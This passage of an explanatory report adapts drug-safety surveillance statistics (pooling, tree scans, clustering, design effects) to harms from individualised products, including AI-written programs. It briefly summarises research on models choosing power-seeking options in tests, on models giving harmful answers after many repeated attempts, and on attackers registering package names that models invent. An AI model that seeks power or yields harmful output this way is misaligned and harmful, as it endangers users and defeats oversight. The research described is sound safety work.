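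However, a negative test does not rule out that the treatment contributed to the cancer. Berg and colleagues point out that the chemotherapy before the infusion may weaken the body's ability to remove cells that are turning cancerous. Inflammation caused by the CAR T cells might also help an existing group of abnormal cells grow. In either case, the therapy would contribute to a cancer that contains none of its cells, and the reviewers' criteria would classify the case as "unlikely".

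Most second cancers after CAR T-cell therapy are not T-cell cancers. Lorentzen and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,517 patients with lymphoma or myeloma, 326 of whom developed a second cancer. Only five of these were T-cell cancers, according to Berg and colleagues, while more than half arose in the bone marrow cells that produce other types of blood cell. Lorentzen and colleagues attribute most second cancers to earlier treatment and the patients' existing risk. If the therapy slightly increased the rate of these more common cancers without leaving its gene in them, investigators would need a good comparison group to detect the increase.

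Half of the EMA's cases had no test. Sometimes there was no suitable sample or the patient had not consented, but often nobody had recorded a reason. Doctors have little incentive to order the test, since the result rarely affects a patient's treatment. The EMA responded by requiring manufacturers to arrange the collection and testing of leftover tumour samples. For software, the nearest equivalent to the inserted gene is a log of what the program did, which, like a tumour sample, can be examined only if someone has kept it.

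### Treating six products as one class

Although only five of the six products had at least one reported case, the EMA concluded that the risk applied to all six, because they work in the same way and their manufacturers all use viruses to insert a gene into T cells. It changed the product information and had a letter sent to doctors, but judged that the benefits of all six still outweighed the risks. According to Lorentzen and colleagues, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent type of warning, to the whole class.

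When few people have received a product, the absence of cancer cases is weak evidence that it is safe. If 1,000 patients had received the sixth product and it carried the average risk, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no cases. Waiting for cancers to appear with each product before issuing a warning about it would have delayed the warning for patients on the less common products.

Grouping products can also hide differences between them. Five of the seven tumours tested after BCMA-directed products, which treat multiple myeloma, carried the inserted gene, compared with two of the 12 tested after the other products, which target a protein called CD19. The EMA saw no obvious differences between products, and these numbers are too small and selective to establish any. Nobody had tested 12 of the 16 tumours that followed products made with one of the two types of virus. The decision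 to group all six products rested mainly on knowledge of how the treatment works, because the counts could not show whether the risk was equal.

### Following patients for 15 years

Most of the cancers with a known date appeared within a year of the infusion, but the patients have not been followed long enough to rule out later ones. Manufacturers are therefore running studies intended to follow patients for 15 years, mainly through two international registries of transplant and cell therapy patients.

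FDA's *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (2025), a draft guidance on cell and gene therapies, explains why ordinary health records may not be enough. Diagnostic codes can lag behind new treatments, patients change insurers, and even a large database may contain too few people with a rare disease. A registry, which collects the same information about everyone who enrols, can avoid some of these problems. It can also store genetic data and tissue. But the people who enrol may be more or less ill than those who don't.

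FDA also addresses problems that can arise over such a long period. A child who enters a study at age five will be an adult before it ends and will then need to give their own consent. A manufacturer might close, so FDA recommends that it plan how follow-up would continue and who would pay. The study plan should also explain how local doctors would obtain a tissue sample if a patient develops a second cancer far from the hospital that gave the infusion.

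### Gene editors that differ in one part

CAR T-cell products vary because patients' cells do, but in newer genetic treatments the developer changes the design for each patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a life-threatening liver enzyme deficiency with a gene editor designed for the baby's own mutation. A conventional trial was impossible because there was no other patient to enrol.

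A gene editor of this kind includes a protein that changes DNA and a *guide RNA*, a short molecule that leads the protein to a matching stretch of DNA. To treat a patient with a different mutation in the same gene, developers may need to replace only the guide.

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026) describes how such treatments could be approved. A developer would have to identify the genetic cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it and confirm that the treatment reached its target. The developer would then compare the patients' progress with the usual course of the disease and show that they had improved.

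FDA would let a developer include several versions of an editor, which the agency calls *variants*, in one application if they differ in their guides but correct the gene in the same way. The developer could test some variants in patients and later add others that had never been in a trial, on the grounds that they work by the same well-supported mechanism.

Each new variant would still need its own laboratory tests to show that it edits the intended place and to check for *off-target* edits, which are changes at other places in the DNA that resemble the target. A new guide can match different places from the old one, so finding no off-target edits with the first variant doesn't rule them out for the second.

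Suppose a company has 40 variants and treats three patients with each. All 40 use the same fatty particle to carry the editor into the liver, and the particle injures the liver in 5% of patients. About six of the 120 patients would be injured, which could be enough for investigators to notice a pattern. If they looked at each variant separately, they would expect to see no injuries in about 86% of them.

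Now suppose one guide causes a harmful off-target edit in 10% of the people who receive it. There is a 73% chance that none of its three patients would be harmed. Even if one were, counting all the variants together would show a single event among 120 patients, which would not stand out. Detecting harms like this therefore depends mainly on the laboratory test before treatment.

FDA applies similar reasoning to antisense oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material that attach to the RNA copied from a gene and change how much protein the cell makes. Some patients need a strand that matches a mutation only they have. Strands with the same chemistry can share some side effects, such as kidney or liver damage, so developers can rely partly on experience with earlier strands and should monitor patients for those problems. They should also use computer or laboratory methods to check whether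 each strand could attach to the wrong RNA.

The agency expects to have little safety data when it approves these treatments. It says it will probably require further safety studies or agree on them with the developer, and that it may require long-term follow-up for gene-editing treatments. It also plans to watch for reports of unexpected or delayed harms. A disproportionality analysis of the reports for a single variant would be close to useless, because the variant might be given to only two patients.

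### How far can evidence from one variant carry?

The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, a professional body for researchers who study medicines in large populations, objected that the draft would let developers extend evidence from one variant to another but doesn't say how FDA would judge their similarity or how similar they must be (ISPE, 2026). The society proposed that FDA consider how alike the variants are in their mechanism, role in the disease, expected effects and safety, and that developers have to provide more new evidence when the differences are greater.

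ISPE also asked FDA to specify how long follow-up after approval should last when patients receive repeated doses or when a developer adds variants, and what part registries and health records should play in monitoring. The draft mentions long-term follow-up only for gene editors, but ISPE says other individualised treatments may need it too.

Law and medical ethics scholars Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for treatments that suit one patient or a few. But in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they note that FDA officials have publicly described a wider scope than the draft does. An article by agency leaders suggested that the approach could also be available for common diseases. Extending it that far would weaken the reason for accepting so little evidence, since a developer can usually run a proper trial when there are many patients.

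FDA has not issued a final version of the framework that settles these objections. The framework was still a draft in July 2026, according to Life Science Leader's *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines* (2026). On October 27 the agency published a second, narrower draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), and took comments on it until November 27.

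The October draft partly answers ISPE. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the Michigan trade association MichBio, a developer would define in advance an "Individualized Feature Space" that sets out which parts of the treatment may vary and by how much. For example, it might allow changes to the guide but not to the protein. FDA would treat a new variant within these limits as a manufacturing change, and the developer might not need another clinical trial. The developer would need FDA's approval before widening the limits, and a change that introduced major new risks might require a separate application.

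Developers would still have to test every combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. The boundaries also depend on each developer's own scientific case, which FDA would have to assess, so two companies could have quite different boundaries. MichBio adds that the draft does not establish that laboratory results predict what happens in patients.

### Compounded drugs and missing reports

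Products made for one person do not always come with good records. Compounding pharmacists mix or alter medicines to suit particular patients, for instance by turning a tablet into a liquid for someone who can't swallow it. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs before patients receive them. Federal law requires larger compounders that register as "outsourcing facilities" to report serious unexpected reactions, but many state-licensed pharmacies have no duty to report harms to the FDA.

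When the diabetes and weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide were in short supply, pharmacies began compounding them on a large scale. By July 31, 2025, the FDA had received 605 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide and 545 with compounded tirzepatide. The agency believes many more went unreported. Compounders object that nobody has verified these reports, and that the brand-name drugs also cause nausea, vomiting and other common side effects. The number of reports alone therefore can't show that compounding was at fault.

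That objection is sound, but the same lack of information means the low count can't be used as evidence of safety either. FDA knows how many patients have received CAR T cells, but it has no complete record of who has injected compounded semaglutide, for how long, or which pharmacy supplied it.

The products can also differ in ways that a report may not capture. For example, one pharmacy might supply semaglutide at 2.5 milligrams per millilitre and another at 5. Ten units on a standard insulin syringe is a tenth of a millilitre, which contains 0.25 milligrams from the first pharmacy and 0.5 from the second. If a patient switches from the first pharmacy to the second and keeps drawing 10 units, the dose doubles.

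FDA did find a problem of this kind by reading individual reports. In July 2024 it warned that some patients had injected five to 20 times the intended dose of compounded semaglutide, often because they were unfamiliar with drawing medicine from a vial. Some needed hospital treatment. The vials came from different pharmacies, but the mistakes were similar enough for the agency to recognise them and warn all users of such vials.

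Statistical methods can find a pattern of harm in a regulator's database only if someone has reported the cases. In 2019 FDA disclosed that inspectors at BioTE Medical, a company that marketed individually prescribed, compounded hormone pellets, had found records of 4,202 adverse events that nobody had reported to the agency, including possible links to cancers, strokes and heart attacks. The records did not prove that the pellets had caused any of these, but regulators had lost the chance to investigate the events as they came in.

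### Devices designed within limits

Hospitals also use implants and surgical guides made to fit one patient. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that develops common rules, distinguishes three types in *Definitions for Personalized Medical Devices* (2018):

| Type | How it is individual | Who is responsible for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Custom-made | A health professional requests it in writing for one person with particular needs | The professional specifies the design features |
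| Patient-matched | The manufacturer fits it to the patient's anatomy within a specified design envelope | The manufacturer, perhaps after consulting a professional |
| Adaptable | A professional adjusts a mass-produced device for the patient, following validated instructions | The manufacturer |

A *design envelope* is the range within which a patient-matched device may vary. It sets the minimum and maximum dimensions and limits on mechanical performance and other properties. The regulator reviews this range and the process for making the devices, so the manufacturer does not need separate approval for each patient's device. The FDA's proposed Individualized Feature Space would do something similar for gene editors.

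A company that makes plates to cover holes in the skull might shape each one from the patient's scan. Its design envelope might allow holes 30 to 120 millimetres wide and plates 2 to 5 millimetres thick. The company couldn't test every possible plate, so it would test the ones most likely to fail, such as the thinnest plate over the widest hole. If that plate withstood the required force, smaller and thicker ones of the same material should too.

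The envelope also helps after a failure. If a patient's plate cracks, engineers can retrieve its design file and check whether the plate was within the limits. A plate outside them would suggest an error in the company's design process. If the plate was within them, the limits themselves might be too generous, or the material might have been faulty. The company could then search its files for similar plates and contact those patients without waiting for a second crack. It could leave out patients whose plates were much thicker.

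This approach depends on predicting the worst case. A plate's strength usually changes gradually with its thickness, so a test at the edge of the range provides evidence about everything inside it. Gene editors are less predictable, because changing a few letters in a guide can direct it to a different part of the DNA, so FDA would require an off-target test for each editor, even within an approved range.

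AI-written programs resemble the guides more than the plates. Ruth's program would have worked after the restart if it had saved her confirmed doses to permanent storage, which might have taken only a few more lines of code. An AI company could still set limits, for instance by requiring every reminder program to use the same tested component for storing doses. Like the fixed parts of a gene editor, that component could be tested thoroughly and corrected for everyone. The code around it would need a separate check in each program.

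## What can be counted when no two artifacts are alike?

The 12 rash reports that flagged Daniel's tablet all concerned one product. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports about AI-written artifacts, and 912 of them describe a double dose of medicine. One generator wrote the artifacts in 400 of the 100,000 reports, including 12 of those that describe a double dose. The totals are the same as for the tablet, but each of the 12 patients used a different reminder program.

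If investigators treat every program as a separate product, each of the 12 has one report and an expected count of 912 / 100,000, or about 0.009. The lower bound of the information component is then about −2.2 for each program, and it has to be above zero for a program to be flagged. If investigators count by generator instead, the lower bound is 0.61, the same as for the tablet, and they flag the generator.

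*Pooling* means counting different artifacts together because they share a cause, such as a generator or a type of fault. The result depends heavily on where investigators draw the boundary:

| How investigators group the reports | Double doses | Expected | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program separately | 1 | 0.009 | −2.2 |
| Three generators, because the company changed the model twice | 4 each | 1.22 | −0.37 |
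| Two generators, because it changed the model once | 6 each | 1.82 | 0.07 |
| One generator | 12 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
| All the company's generators, with 4,000 reports | 45 | 36.5 | −0.20 |

Groups that are too narrow have too few reports. The group in the last row is so broad that it mixes the 12 double doses with 3,600 reports on generators with no particular problem, and the excess can no longer be distinguished from chance.

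### Seven ways to group reports

A generator is only one possible unit of counting. Each unit can reveal a different kind of shared cause, and each requires different information from the report:

| Unit | What it can reveal | What investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A fault that arises only from one combination of model, instructions and tools | A record of all three at the time |
| Model version | A bad habit that one model brings to every app built on it | The exact version, not just the brand |
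| System prompt (an app developer's standing instructions to the model) | An instruction that backfires, such as "keep programs short" | The developer's instructions, which may be secret |
| Template or library | A flaw in code that many programs copy or load | A list of each program's components |
| Fault type | One mistake that several generators make, even if it leads to different injuries | Someone to examine the artifact |
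| Task | A request that most models get wrong | The user's request |
| User group | Harm concentrated among, say, people who take eight medicines | Facts about the user, which may be private |

Ruth's fall could count under all seven units. Libraries are the easiest to act on, because a developer can correct the shared code. A company creates such a unit in advance when it makes its model build within set limits, like the design envelope of a skull plate.

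Pooling helps only if separate artifacts tend to have the same faults. Researchers have tested whether they do, using programs, the packages that programs load, and answers to questions.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on each answer. This helps most if the programs fail independently, because then a majority is rarely wrong at the same time. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar reflections showed a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and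 then ran on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that, given how often each program failed, this would have happened on 127 tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

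About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. If these had been four people's private programs, their owners would have reported failures that occurred in different circumstances, and an investigator would probably have had to read the code to see that the cause was the same.

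In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

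Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least one test. In 81 of those pairs, both failed exactly the same tests. Because the same mistake appeared across several tools, counting failures by task would reveal it more clearly than counting them by generator.

The programs were also diverse. Twenty-seven of the 48 made no mistakes. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

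*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) varied the model, language and prompting strategy across 224 programming problems to find out which differences matter most. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompting strategy, which is a reason to try the model version as the first unit. However, these were contest problems with precise instructions. Ruth's request was much vaguer, and the user's wording may matter more when requests are vague.

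### The same invented package in many programs

Most programs load packages, which are pieces of ready-made code from public registries. AI models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malware, which then reaches anyone who follows the model's instructions. These faults are unusually easy to count together because they can be matched by the exact package name, without anyone judging whether two faults are similar.

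Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different names of packages that don't exist. They then repeated 500 of the requests that had produced such a name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Some of these faults are therefore stable properties of a model, while others are closer to accidents. The models also mostly invented different names, with 81% coming from only one model.

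Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same requests on five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names in total. On average, two models' lists of invented names shared 22% of the names that appeared on either list. Only 104 names appeared on all five lists.

Those 104 names were also the ones models used most. They are less than 5% of the names but, by Churilov's counts, account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented package. Sorting reports by model would split the evidence on each of these names five ways. The danger is real but has been limited so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered, at least one of them with malware.

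Smaller models can invent packages far more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one small model invented 63% of the packages it recommended for the programming language Rust. This figure is not directly comparable with Churilov's because the requests and languages differed. Still, a report that mentions only "an AI coding assistant" could refer to either kind of model.

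Sometimes the user's request introduces the fault. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a user who asks for help with a package that doesn't exist. The request misled 16 of 17 models, including one that provided an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Because all 16 failures came from the same request, sorting reports by model would make them look like separate problems.

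Security flaws can recur when the same model builds the same feature. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs, many of them web applications such as shops and blogs, and scanned the code for flaws. A given model tended to build a feature, such as a login or a checkout page, with the same flaws even when the researchers reworded the request or asked for a different type of application. At best, lists of each feature's usual flaws covered an average of 85% of the scanner's findings in a type of application not used to compile the lists. Not all of the scanner's findings are flaws that an attacker could exploit, but the result suggests that counting by a combination of two units, such as model and feature, may sometimes work better than counting by either alone.

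### Wrong answers that agree

Conversations are harder to compare than package names, so researchers have often used multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

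Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more alike. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option might also mislead people.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. People who ask different companies' chatbots what to do about a missed tablet might likewise get the same bad advice in different words. Each chatbot might draw too few reports to reveal the problem, but pooling reports across chatbots by type of mistake might provide enough.

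For open-ended requests, the evidence is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 such requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. They measured the similarity of the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, and identical ones would score 1. A single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

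*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline for judging similarity. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a paragraph about oxygen, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

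Changing the instructions can also make answers less alike. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. An app's system prompt could therefore affect how alike its conversations are, and perhaps how many of them share a mistake.

### Partial pooling

Counting every app separately can leave each one with too few reports, but combining them all can hide one bad app among many good ones. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which each app's estimate draws on the others, more heavily when the app has little data.

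Let *O* be an app's observed count of some harm and *E* its expected count. Let *r* be the ratio of observed to expected counts for the whole group, and let *k* set how strongly the group influences each member. Then:

Adjusted ratio = (*O* + *k* × *r*) / (*E* + *k*)

With *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, this is the ratio inside the information component. The information component pulls every estimate towards "no more than expected", while partial pooling pulls it towards what investigators have seen in related products.

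Suppose four apps use the same model, and the harm is a double dose. Together they have 24 reports against an expected 12, so *r* is 2. With *k* also set at 2, the estimates are:

| App | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| D | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

App C has the highest raw ratio, but that ratio is based on a single report. After adjustment, app B is the most worrying, and an investigator who can examine only one system prompt should probably start with app B's. App D has no reports, which is some evidence in its favour, but not enough to suggest that it is free of the problem.

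The value of *k* depends on how much the apps' true ratios differ. The usual statistical model treats the counts as Poisson and the true ratios as gamma-distributed, which makes *k* equal to *r* divided by the variance of the true ratios. Here *k* = 2 implies a variance of 1, so most apps would have true ratios between about 1 and 3. If the true ratios differed less, *k* would be larger and the estimates would be closer together. Statisticians normally estimate *k* from the data, which is difficult with only four apps. Drug-safety researchers use a related method called the gamma Poisson shrinker, which *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* applies to health plan records.

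Partial pooling can't identify which individual program is dangerous. One of the 12 reminder programs has one report against an expected 0.009, a raw ratio of about 110. If its generator's ratio is 3.3 and *k* is 2, the program's adjusted ratio is 3.8. Nearly all of that comes from the generator's ratio, and each of the other 11 programs would have the same adjusted ratio.

The method can also mislead when a fault is unrelated to what the group shares. If app B's developer had written a uniquely bad instruction, the other three apps' records would still lower app B's estimate, even though they are irrelevant to that fault. The same problem arises with a gene editor that has one harmful guide.

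### Searching a tree of faults

Investigators often don't know in advance how broad a group should be, and trying many groupings makes false alarms more likely. The *tree-based scan statistic* searches many levels of grouping and adjusts for the number of groupings it tries. Martin Kulldorff proposed it in 2003 for disease surveillance, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*.

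In drug safety, the tree usually consists of diagnoses. A specific diagnosis, such as paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, is a *leaf*. It belongs to larger branches, up to "diseases of the digestive system". For each possible *cut*, meaning a leaf or a whole branch, the software tests whether patients on a drug have more cases than expected.

For AI-written software, the tree could consist of faults. Suppose one generator has 60 fault reports. Investigators work out the expected numbers from how common each fault is in reports on all generators, and score every cut with a log-likelihood ratio. A form of the one in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* is:

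Score = *c* × ln(*c* / *e*) + (*C* − *c*) × ln((*C* − *c*) / (*C* − *e*))

Here *c* is the observed count in the cut, *e* is the expected count, and *C* is the total, 60. The score is zero if the cut has no more reports than expected.

| Cut | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reminder faults | 24 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Reminder rings twice (any reason) | 14 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Rings twice after a restart | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
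| Rings twice after a clock change | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rings twice after the owner adds a second phone | 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Reminder fails to ring | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| All other faults | 36 | 43 | 0 |

The branch between the three specific faults and "all reminder faults" scores highest, which suggests that the generator has a general problem tracking confirmed doses. None of the three specific faults stands out, and "all reminder faults" is too broad.

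To test whether a score of 6.2 could be due to chance, the software creates, say, 999 random datasets in which the generator has no unusual faults. It searches the whole tree in each one and keeps the highest score. If one of the 999 reaches 6.2, the *p*-value is (1 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.002. Because every random dataset gets the same search as the real one, the *p*-value accounts for the number of cuts.

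Most leaves in a detailed tree of software faults would have no reports. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* adapts the method to data with many zeros. The random datasets still don't correct for differences between users, such as one generator being popular with frail people. A single tree also can't hold all seven units, because they overlap. For example, two programs might share a fault but not a model, while one of them shares a model with a third program. Investigators could search several trees, but they would then have to adjust for that larger search as well.

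### Grouping reports by meaning

A new kind of harm may not fit any category in the tree. Investigators can instead derive groups from the reports themselves. Software converts each report into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups reports whose embeddings are close together. A person or a language model then reads a sample from each group and names the group, for example "reminder repeated after restart". Anthropic's system Clio groups conversations in a similar way.

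Ruth might write, "My alarm went off again after the phone updated," and someone else, "My alarm went off again after I flew to Madrid." The two reports sound alike but describe different faults. A third person might report that the battery died and a husband got two insulin injections. That could well be the same fault as Ruth's, though the two reports share almost no words. Clustering would probably group the first two reports and leave out the third.

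Schaeffer and colleagues' work on metaphors shows how unstable such groups can be. Jiang and colleagues had plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time in two dimensions, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots of new answers, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. They also applied three clustering methods to 2,150 of Jiang and colleagues' answers. One found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on the settings, another found five and the third found four.

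They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. About 90% mentioned a river, and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, which was not the second most common comparison. The rest fell into many small groups. Jiang and colleagues now describe the two clusters more cautiously, as regions that stand out in the picture.

Testing more clusters raises the risk of a false alarm. If investigators test each cluster for an excess of reports on one generator, with independent tests and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with four clusters and 65% with 42. But with fewer clusters, a rare and dangerous fault may go unnoticed in a large one. The method that found five clusters left 10.7% of the answers ungrouped, and in a collection of safety reports, the first cases of a new harm might be among those.

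Investigators can reduce these risks by testing the similarity threshold on reports known to involve different faults in the same kind of program. Reports about unrelated products would make the test too easy, as they did for the metaphors. Running several clustering methods also helps, because a group that appears under all of them is less likely to result from one method's settings.

The most important precaution is to test a group on different reports from the ones used to find it. If an analyst notices a cluster because most of its reports concern one generator, a test on those reports will almost inevitably find an excess. It is better to define the group from older reports, write down which reports qualify, and count only those that arrive afterwards. Waiting for new reports takes time, and people may still be getting hurt, so investigators should examine a few of the suspect programs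 straight away.

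## Where do population statistics still fail?

Counting by generator exposed the 12 double doses because many of that generator's programs went wrong in a similar way. Often only a few programs will. Suppose 1% of people with a reminder program take a double dose in a given month, usually through forgetfulness, and one program in 1,000 has a fault that raises its owner's risk to 50%.

### One dangerous program in a thousand

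Across all the generator's users, the monthly risk is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50%, or 1.049%. To notice the difference, investigators would compare these users with similar people whose risk is 1%. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The study needs about 660,000 people per group. Of the generator's 660,000 users, about 660 would have a dangerous program, and 330 of those would take a double dose. About 6,600 users with sound programs would also take a double dose.

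Collecting more data is a poor remedy for this *dilution*. It helps far more to find a feature that separates suspect programs from the rest. Suppose a scanner flags the 1% of programs that keep confirmed doses in temporary memory, and every dangerous program is among them. One in ten flagged programs is then dangerous:

| Programs compared with a group at 1% risk | Risk | People needed per group |
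|---|---|---|
| All the generator's programs | 1.049% | 660,000 |
| Flagged programs | 5.9% | 210 |
| Dangerous programs only | 50% | 9 |

Investigators would have to scan about 21,000 programs to find 210 flagged ones, which a computer can do quickly. But they need to know what to scan for, and they usually know that only after somebody has examined a program that failed.

### Harms too rare to appear in the data

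If a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, investigators need to observe about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. One case is rarely enough to act on, and they need about 630,000 uses for the same chance of seeing three, the minimum under the common flagging rule for drug reports. If people report only 6% of cases, the median estimate for medicines, it takes about five million uses to have a 95% chance of receiving even one report.

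A chatbot with a billion users gets that much use very quickly. An app with 5,000 users who each ask one question a day takes 60 days to reach even 300,000 questions.

Developers can learn about some rare failures sooner by giving a model the same request many times, since its answers vary between runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's *elicitation probability* as the share of answers that show some unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a larger set.

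For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% each produce a dangerous answer at least 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest 0.1% do so at least 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 9.21 and 6.91. Under Jones and colleagues' model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies this figure by the same factor, here 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 5.18 and then 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should produce a dangerous answer about 2% of the time. This example uses only two points, whereas the researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

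They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how likely a model given the worst of these prompts would be to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This second test resembles searching for one bad app among many built on the same model.

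The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and they assume that later users will ask the same kinds of questions. They are also based on only ten data points, so they depend on which requests happened to be in the test.

Measuring tiny probabilities by repetition takes many repetitions, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to need fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration had raised its probability. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely as it would be from the original. The original's estimated risk is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Repeating the request 500 times on the original model would probably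 produce no harmful answers.

Judging a model by a single answer to each request can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. But the method that needs less computation requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

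Both teams relied on a person or another model being able to recognise the harm in the answer itself. Ruth's program would have passed such a check, because its code looks reasonable and fails only when the phone restarts.

### Ten thousand programs that count as 99

The calculations so far treat every program as a separate piece of evidence. But programs from one generator share its habits, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 unrelated programs. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of programs by the *design effect*:

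Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of programs from one generator, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. The correlation is 0 if a failure in one program does not help predict failures in the others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With 10,000 programs and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 101, so the programs provide as much information as about 99 independent ones. Even a million programs from the same generator would provide less information than 100 independent ones.

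Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when the harm is uncommon. If the average risk is 1%, it means that the risks of different generators have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, as large as the average itself. An analyst can estimate one generator's risk well from ten thousand of its programs, but learns little from them about another generator's risk. An analyst who used them to estimate the risk of AI-written reminder programs in general might report a range of 0.8% to 1.2%, when the evidence supports only about 0% to 3%.

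The remedy is to sample from many generators. Taking 100 programs from each of 100 generators also yields 10,000 programs, but they provide as much information as about 5,000 independent ones.

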